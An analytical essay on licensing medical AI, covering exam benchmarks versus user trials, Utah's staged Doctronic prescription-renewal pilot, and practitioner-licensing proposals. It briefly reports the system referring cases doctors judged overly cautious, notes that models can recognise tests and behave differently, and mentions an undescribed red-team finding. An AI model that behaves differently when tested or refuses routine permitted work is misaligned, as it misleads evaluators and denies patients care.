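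Passing these exams doesn't give an AI system permission to do anything. Researchers choose the questions and mark the answers without a licensing board. A score doesn't lapse and nobody can withdraw it, but it applies only to the version of the model that took the test.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the person who needs it. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

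Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants had to choose among looking after themselves, seeing a GP, getting urgent primary care, going to a hospital emergency department and calling an ambulance. They also had to name the conditions behind their choice, and naming one from the doctors' list was enough.

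The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, without a participant in between:

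| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while chatting with participants | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using. In all three groups that used models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and model users were no better than the control group at choosing the right action. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

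### Where the knowledge got lost

Participants didn't always give the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

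The models also made mistakes of their own. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another case, two participants described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and correctly told the other to go to hospital, since the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

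Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only a slightly higher share than among the models' suggestions.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases alone and about 69% in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The second loss was larger, with the participants' final answers falling at least another 34 points. A model that asked better questions could recover much of the first loss, but to reduce the second it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions the user should take seriously.

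The researchers compared each model's score on 236 exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions with how well its users did, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

A cheaper trial, in which another language model played the patient, did not predict the results either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they struggled with different scenarios than people did. A regulator who relied on them could therefore approve a system that fails with real patients.

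The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, so they had to remember symptoms from a page instead of feeling them, and had less reason to be careful. People in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. All three models are also now old.

### Newer trials

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google, 2026) was a larger study of people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a medical chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

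The study counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a doctor. The two versions that asked standard medical history questions produced accurate lists 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Independent doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists, but they could not question the patients themselves.

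This is good evidence that an interview recovers information patients would otherwise leave out. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the patient concluded from it, so the study doesn't address the larger of the two losses in the Oxford trial. The study also relied on participants to report their diagnoses correctly.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on users. Google gave 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one of two agents designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. These results don't show whether the participants then got better care, since someone can feel well prepared and still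 forget to tell the doctor about chest pain.

Trained users seem to get much more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Most were several years into their degree, so they could presumably tell good suggestions from bad ones. The trial was small and covered one specialty, but it suggests that a permission for medical AI should specify who may use the system, since the same model might be safe for a nurse to use but unsafe for the public.

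*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 short cases, ten times each. The models had to say whether the patient needed emergency care, other medical care or none. The best model got 74% right. Newer models were no better overall, though the reasoning models had become better at recognising when a patient could stay at home.

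### Right once or right every time

Most exams ask each question once, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asks easy questions repeatedly and in slightly different forms. This set of test questions has 544 items in 136 groups of four. Each group is based on a question that people find easy but at least one recent model got wrong at least once in four tries. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

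The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score gives credit for a group of four versions of a question only if the model gets all four right on every attempt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the weakest scored 80.5%. They solved every group when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do all of the tasks, but not reliably.

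Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to license two AI systems that each renew prescriptions correctly 97% of the time. It tests both on 100 kinds of case, four times per kind. System A always gets the same three kinds wrong, while System B has a 3% chance of getting any given case wrong.

| System | Correct on a single try | Kinds of case right at least once | Kinds of case right all four times |
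|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 97 | 97 |
| B | 97% | 100 | About 89 |

System A is much easier to license than System B, even though an ordinary exam would give them the same mark and counting any success in four tries would favour System B. The regulator can find the three kinds of case System A gets wrong, such as patients with kidney disease, and exclude them from its scope of practice. No such limit would remove System B's errors, so a pharmacist would have to keep checking all of its work. The last column distinguishes the two systems, and the best models in Humanity's First Exam look more like System B.

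People are more consistent than AI systems, at least on simple tasks. A carpenter who has just hung a door correctly will probably hang an identical one correctly ten minutes later, so an examiner learns a lot from watching once. But people have lapses too, so a fair standard for an AI system might come from giving pharmacists the same repeated cases as the system and measuring how often they get all of them right.

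The 85.8% does not estimate how often a prescribing system would succeed. More than half of the questions include a picture, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The questions were also chosen partly because models had failed them. To estimate a prescribing system's success rate, a regulator would have to repeat the exercise with prescription cases.

The study of the reactor operators' exam applied a similar standard to a real licensing test. It scored a model separately on fourteen sittings, so a strong result on one could not make up for a weak result on another, and it did not round scores up to the pass mark. Before the researchers adapted it, the model answered only about 52% of the questions correctly. Text about running reactors is much scarcer than text about medicine or law, so success in one licensed field may not carry over to another.

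Average scores can also hide unfinished work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored the same models in two ways on business tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4% on the ordinary score but only 49.6% on the score for complete answers. A client would likewise consider a contract incomplete if it had nine good clauses but lacked the tenth.

### What an exam for people leaves out

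A doctor who passes the licensing exam has also spent years around patients. The exam doesn't have to check whether she can calm a frightened man enough to find out what tablets he takes, because her training has probably given her some practice at it. In people, the knowledge the exam samples tends to come with skills it doesn't test. A language model can acquire the knowledge from text without those skills, so the same mark is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

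The writer of a medical exam question has also done much of the work already by deciding which symptoms matter and listing them in a sensible order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague worry and a usable medical question the "preformulation gap" and points out that ordinary benchmarks never test it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly argues that current models have the medical knowledge, but their training does not teach them to notice what is missing from a case. Bar exam questions have the same weakness because they include facts that a real client might forget to mention.

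The answer format also matters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on the same cases in several formats. When the cases were in everyday wording and the models could answer freely, they underrated the urgency of 50% of emergencies. This fell to 20.8% when they had to pick a lettered answer to the same wording. The figures seem to rest on only four emergency cases, so the exact percentages mean little, but a multiple-choice exam may well hide mistakes that a model makes when it has to write its own advice.

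Exam questions also give accurate information, which patients and the internet don't always do. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), language models' average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added misleading context to medical questions. A system that renews prescriptions will deal with patients who wrongly insist that their doctor doubled the dose.

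Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data contained the test questions. MedQA has been public since 2021, so a model may remember some of the answers. It is hard to say how much this inflates the scores, but it can't explain all of them. The doctors in the Oxford trial wrote new scenarios, and the models working alone still named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Keeping questions secret helps, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has withheld 432 of the exam's 544 questions.

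Some models can also recognise a test, and may then behave differently from how they would at work.

### Exams as a minimum

There is still a good case for keeping exams as a first requirement. A system that doesn't know that two drugs are dangerous together should not be renewing prescriptions, however well it interviews patients. An exam can reveal that gap before any patient is at risk. If a regulator repeated the exam after each change of model, a sudden drop in the score would be a useful warning.

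Ten of the fourteen models in *From Small to Large* beat GPT-4's 2023 score on MedQA, so the bar is now very low, and a pass is about as uninformative as passing the carpenters' exam, which 95% of candidates passed. Models have more room to improve on PubMedQA, another medical benchmark, where the best score in 2026 was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

A regulator could also mark the exam differently. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical safety, weights mistakes by severity. Germany's master carpenters have to reach a minimum mark in every field of trade theory, and a prescribing exam could likewise fail any system that does badly on drug interactions. In Spain's exam, the penalty for wrong answers is too small to discourage guessing. A guess gains marks on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being right, and even the answers that the models were least sure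 of were right 29% to 47% of the time, so a model gains marks by answering nearly everything. A system that prescribes drugs should often ask a pharmacist instead of answering.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing a system with the people who will use it before any release to the public, and an exam cannot replace such a trial. Cost is a weak reason to skip one. In their own study, they paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in total, and collected all of their data in under eight weeks. The doctors' time would have cost more, but a company that hopes to sell medical advice to millions of people can afford it.

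## Utah's staged permission for AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 by answering questions from an AI system run by the company Doctronic. Doctronic's agreement with the state reduces doctors' supervision of the system in three stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The programme tests the system on real patients, unlike an exam, though at first a doctor checks every renewal before it goes out.

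A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network whose records show what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about her reason for taking the drug, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends her pharmacy one for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if she asks for a human, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, a power a bit like the foreman's right to send a carpenter home.

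### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend such rules for a limited test. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft", the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

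The licensing division promises to take no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the system only renews prescriptions and the company keeps to its safety plan. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The promise works as a licence because it permits work that would otherwise be illegal. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human".

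In Utah, a doctor can be named as the prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient, and the division will not discipline that doctor for relying on the system. Utah thus excuses the doctor from much the same duty that California places on a building firm's qualifying individual, who has to supervise the work.

The agreement gives Doctronic permission without tying the permission to any version of the system, and Doctronic promises regular updates in its plan. The office's director has to approve changes to the plan in writing, but no clause requires a new test when the company replaces the underlying model. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool significantly with less scrutiny than it faced the first time, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's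 AI prescribing pilot*.

Patients can still sue, and the state cannot waive federal law. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Otherwise it expires after 12 months, though it can be extended once for up to 12 more.

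### A list of 192 drugs

The agreement covers 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamin E and melatonin to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last claim is doubtful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine (for the thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure), which patients need blood tests to take safely. The office itself proposed requiring up-to-date blood tests for some of the listed drugs, including the anti-clotting drug apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing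 flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

This permission is much wider than the one a welder gets from a single test, because Doctronic's first 250 patients count towards all 192 drugs, whichever ones they take.

### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement reduces supervision according to how many patients the system has handled:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures added in this phase |
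|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases the system referred to doctors | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

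The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no threshold for any of them. As written, the system moves to phase two after 250 patients, whether doctors agreed with it 99% of the time or 60%. This is much like the hours requirement in a carpenter's apprenticeship.

Officials later added the condition that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They still gave no number, so somebody at the office has to judge whether the results are good enough, much as the carpenters' committee does every six months. A fixed target for agreement with doctors could tempt the company to refer every slightly difficult case to a human, which would raise the score but make the system less useful. But without a threshold,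 outsiders can't tell which results would keep the system in phase one, and the office could lower its standard without anyone noticing.

Published accounts differ on how many renewals doctors will review. Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* reports that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Nonalgorithmic also gives 250 for each group of medicines, followed by another 1,000 that doctors review afterwards. With nine classes, 250 each would be 2,250 reviews before issue, nine times the number in the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two. For 1,000 patients, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The signed agreement presumably governs, unless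 the office's director has approved a change in writing.

### The study that Doctronic submitted

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded the company, are among the study's authors.

The system and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis in about 95 cases but on the treatment plan in only four, so in at least 91 cases they chose the same treatment for different diagnoses. This is plausible in urgent care, where several kinds of sore throat call for the same rest and painkillers. But it suggests that matching the plan was fairly easy, which makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment less impressive than it looks.

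Renewing a prescription is also a different task from diagnosing an urgent-care patient's new complaint. Someone renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel well, and the system has to detect reasons, such as failing kidneys, to stop a treatment that another clinician chose. The study therefore gives little idea of how often the system would miss such a reason.

Officials say several medical professionals also reviewed the plan before launch, and that the plan includes many of the safeguards they suggested. Their review could improve the plan's design but couldn't measure how well the system renews prescriptions, so nearly all of that evidence had to come from phase one.

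### The first results

The state published five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had found the renewal appropriate for 97% of all recommendations.

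Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The office called caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's own physicians made all of these judgements, as Fierce Healthcare notes, so the company was in effect evaluating its own system.

The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of requests:

| Outcome | Out of every 1,000 requests |
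|---|---|
| System recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| System recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| System referred the request and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| System referred the request and the doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% score favors the system because the second doctor saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the second doctor had instead reviewed all 720 recommendations and had also questioned 9% of them, or 65. Since both doctors questioned 22, each would have questioned another 43 that the other accepted, and both would have accepted 612. The score would then be 85% if both doctors had to accept a recommendation, 91% if only one doctor's opinion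 counted, and 97% if acceptance by either doctor were enough.

On the same assumption, the two doctors would have agreed with each other about 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first doctor agreed with the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This counts in Doctronic's favour, because a system can hardly agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another.

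For safety, however, the share of unsuitable requests that the system lets through matters more. In the first doctor's opinion, 258 of every 1,000 requests needed more attention. The system referred 193 of these but recommended renewing the other 65, so it missed about 25%. If only the 22 recommendations that neither doctor accepted count as misses, the figure is about 10%. Concordance can still be as high as 91% or 97% despite these misses because most requests are straightforward.

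Many of the misses were probably minor. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic's analyses of disagreements rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so this record reflects the doctors' work as well as the system's. The doctors also judged each case on the information the system gathered, so they could have missed any symptom it didn't ask about.

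### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose phase one ended after 250 patients without a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, which makes it easy to see how the evidence would grow:

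| Patients without a serious error | Highest error rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate might be far lower than these limits. But if Doctronic renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors, and 250 cases without a serious error could not rule that out. The limits also hold only if the reviewing doctors catch every error.

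The evidence is much thinner for individual drugs, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is about 1.3 patients each. If each patient renewed only one drug and every drug were equally likely, about 52 drugs would not come up at all. In practice, patients will cluster around common drugs such as statins, leaving more of the list untested. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. An even spread would give those five a total of six or seven patients, so a clean record would be based almost entirely on other drugs.

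Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class, as some press accounts describe, would be a better design. That would mean 250 cases for the five anti-clotting drugs, or about 50 each. The office could also start with a few common drugs and add others as evidence accumulated, which would make the permission more like a welder's.

Phase three has a different weakness, because reviewing only a sample of renewals can miss rare errors. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes ten serious errors. A 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Sampling is better at catching a sudden rise in errors. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, a 5% sample of 500 renewals would contain about 25 errors, and reviewers would almost certainly notice. By the end of the month, though, about 500 patients would have received a bad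 renewal.

The acceptable error rate depends partly on how well doctors do the same job. The office concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. Without a comparison with doctors, it would be hard to tell whether even a measured error rate of 0.5% was a reason to stop AI renewals or expand them.

### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that when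 he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. They invited the board to look at the data but reminded its members that their role was advisory. The power to withdraw the system's permission therefore belongs to the office, not the board. The office claimed "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if the system failed to meet safety benchmarks, but it had not attached numbers to any of those benchmarks.

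This answer works for phase one but is weak for phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported suspension in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

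Part of the dispute was about who should decide which tasks only doctors may do. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". It does, but doing so safely also takes medical knowledge. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor, although the office had consulted doctors before the launch.

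### What the system can see

A patient's Surescripts record shows which drugs she has collected, but her health record may show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. In May the office considered making Doctronic obtain the health record, or arrange a free video appointment, before the system could renew any prescription.

The office decided against a strict requirement. Doctronic would have to recommend one of the two options to each patient but could still renew the prescription if the patient declined, as long as it recorded why. The office argued that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people who most need easier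 renewals. The office also cites an estimate that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

This is probably the best argument for the pilot, because some patients would realistically get no renewal otherwise. However, the office also acknowledges that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill can at least see the customer, and may know her. Nonalgorithmic reports a related objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* from researchers at several universities and hospitals, who wrote that the system can't refer a case to a doctor because of a laboratory result it never receives.

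The office did propose firm conditions for some riskier drugs. Patients on apixaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any request with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. They would also need to see a doctor at about 90 days. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop capping damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Like the limits on a welder's certificate, each of these conditions responds to a known danger. But the office proposed them four months after the system began handling requests.

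### Deliberate misuse and the limits of agreement

An outside team also tested the system by attacking it, a practice called red teaming. In a short summary, the office reported that the team found potential vulnerabilities under "adversarial usage", but it did not describe the attacks. It concluded that the safeguards greatly reduced the chance of harm to typical users and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

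The reassurance about typical users is reasonable, since most people have no reason to trick a system into renewing their own statin. But the list also includes drugs that some people might misuse or pass on, and a trick that works once can spread online within hours. A regulator would want to know whether the company had fixed the weaknesses and whether the same team had tried to trick the system again afterward.

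The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, objected in June to using agreement rates as proof of safety. In a letter, it asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. The college also warned of automation bias, in which a reviewer trusts a computer's recommendation too readily, perhaps after approving forty sensible ones in a row.

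Automation bias would raise the concordance rate without making the system any better. The office could check for it by mixing in cases with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also have some doctors decide on a request before they see the system's recommendation.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and neither the company nor the state appears to have announced a move to phase two by the start of December.

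The latest figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state. Investigative journalists in Utah obtained the data, and Nonalgorithmic summarises their report. Between January and September, the system received 2,317 refill requests and completed fewer than 600. This is a much smaller share than the 72% it had earlier recommended for renewal, perhaps because many people gave up or failed the identity and prescription checks before the system made a decision. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the system and flagged a safety concern. If those 13 were all among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them.

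The system has completed several hundred renewals, so it may well have passed the 250 patients set in the agreement, even if some people renewed more than one drug. The state might be keeping it in phase one until the results satisfy officials, or it might be counting 250 patients for each class. Holding the system back would be to the state's credit, since the text of the agreement does not require the state to do so.

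The state has also started an independent review of the results by ten volunteer clinicians. They have less reason than the company's doctors to favour the system, but they may have little time. If they see only what the system recorded, they will also share the company reviewers' blind spot. The state's slides list changes since the launch, including the removal of one drug, better access to health records and clearer terms on liability.

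The original 12 months ended in late October. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the office has presumably granted the extension. Doctronic would then have until October 2027 at the latest to complete the remaining phases.

Utah has meanwhile approved other health pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the newer pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that outside evaluators will assess them. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, which gives the board an earlier say than it had with Doctronic.

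If the newer pilots also started with 250 supervised cases, that number would suit some tasks better than others. The number ought to depend on how much harm an error could do and how rare the dangerous cases are. A missed warning sign will usually do less damage in an acne patient than in a patient taking an anti-clotting drug.

In November the same office published a draft law on clinical AI with a stricter standard for supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft would not count checking only a sample of outputs, or checking outputs after they reach the patient, as "meaningful review". By that definition, Doctronic's system would have meaningful review only in phase one.

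## Proposals to license clinical AI as a practitioner

Utah let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions by promising not to enforce a rule against that one company. Some doctors and lawyers would prefer a standing licence that any developer could apply for and a board could revoke. Eric Bressman, the doctor who later said Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, published such a plan two months before the pilot began. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues for licensing AI much as states license clinicians. Its closest models are nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients under varying amounts of supervision. The paper says fully independent practice "may still be a stretch", though a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe without a human's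 approval.

### What is wrong with treating AI as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools that way. Most do one narrow job, such as picking out high-risk lung lesions on a scan, so the label can state what the tool is for. A general-purpose model might read the scan, set a drug dose and counsel the patient, and no label could list all its uses in advance.

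*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes two further mismatches. Device review assumes a product that stays the same after approval, but developers of generative models update them often. It also assumes one manufacturer. A clinic's system might combine one company's model, another's extra training and a third's plug-ins, which makes it unclear which company should answer to the regulator.

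A licence deals best with the breadth of tasks an AI system can do, because licensing boards have long experience of writing a scope of practice for people who could do many things. It helps less with divided ownership, since somebody still has to decide which company holds the licence.

### Bressman's steps, from exam to discipline

According to a summary of the plan by CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, the developer gets a licence for the base model and the licensing authority specifies its scope of practice. The scope would set out the model's functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.

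Before getting the licence, the model would have to reach a minimum exam score in every competence it wanted covered. It would then complete a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, which the proposal compares to a doctor's residency. In Miller's terms, the exam covers "knows" and "knows how", and the residency adds "shows how". A board would have to decide how many cases the residency should include. If it set only a total, such as Utah's 250 patients for 192 drugs, most of the licence's scope could easily go untested.

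A licensed model would still need each hospital's approval. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, includes this step in a table comparing clinicians and AI. Hospitals already choose which licensed surgeons may perform which operations. Similarly, a hospital's AI committee would test the model on site, allow some of its licensed functions, and switch it off if it fell below local thresholds. The American crane rule also requires both an outside certificate and an evaluation by the employer.

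Every year the developer would rerun the tests with updated questions and report how the model had performed with patients. A disciplinary board would handle complaints. It could put the system on probation, demand a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also publish a database of disciplined models. As long as each entry identified the version, the database could connect complaints from different clinics, as the stagehands' hiring hall does for employers.

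### Liability that moves with autonomy

Bressman and his co-authors would make liability for harm depend on how closely a system is supervised. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the system had a restricted licence or performed a higher-risk function. The developer would be liable, including for malpractice, once the system worked with more autonomy on lower-risk functions.

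Liability for claims could provide a further check on the system without an examiner. Suppose a company charges $4 per renewal, as Doctronic does, and each successful claim costs it $300,000. If one renewal in 10,000 led to a successful claim, claims would cost an average of $30 per renewal, far more than the fee. The company would need a claim rate below 1 in 75,000 for its fees to cover claims. By the rule of dividing three by the number of cases, showing that the rate was that low would take about 225,000 renewals without a claim. An insurer would probably scrutinize the system more closely than a board that was satisfied with 250 renewals.

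The check is weaker than these invented numbers suggest, because many injured patients never sue. A patient whose kidneys slowly fail may not connect the failure with a renewal eight months earlier. The rule also gives a developer some reason to stay in the supervised stage, where it can sell its product while a doctor bears the risk of approving the output.

The hardest cases would fall between the two stages. For example, a patient might mention dizziness to a system that is allowed to renew routine blood-pressure prescriptions on its own. If the system renewed the tablets and the patient fell, the developer could argue that the dizziness had made this a higher-risk decision, which belonged to the clinic. The clinic could reply that it had never seen the request. A licence would need to state who is responsible for recognising that a case is no longer routine. This should probably be the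 developer, since only its system received the request.

### Systems that act without review of each case

In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel applied the licensing idea to AI systems that work alone. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) quotes their definition of these systems as agents that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review". They argue for allowing such systems because there is a shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients only up to a point, and that pushing more patients through may worsen burnout. He regards systems that take over a defined part of care as the only way to add capacity.

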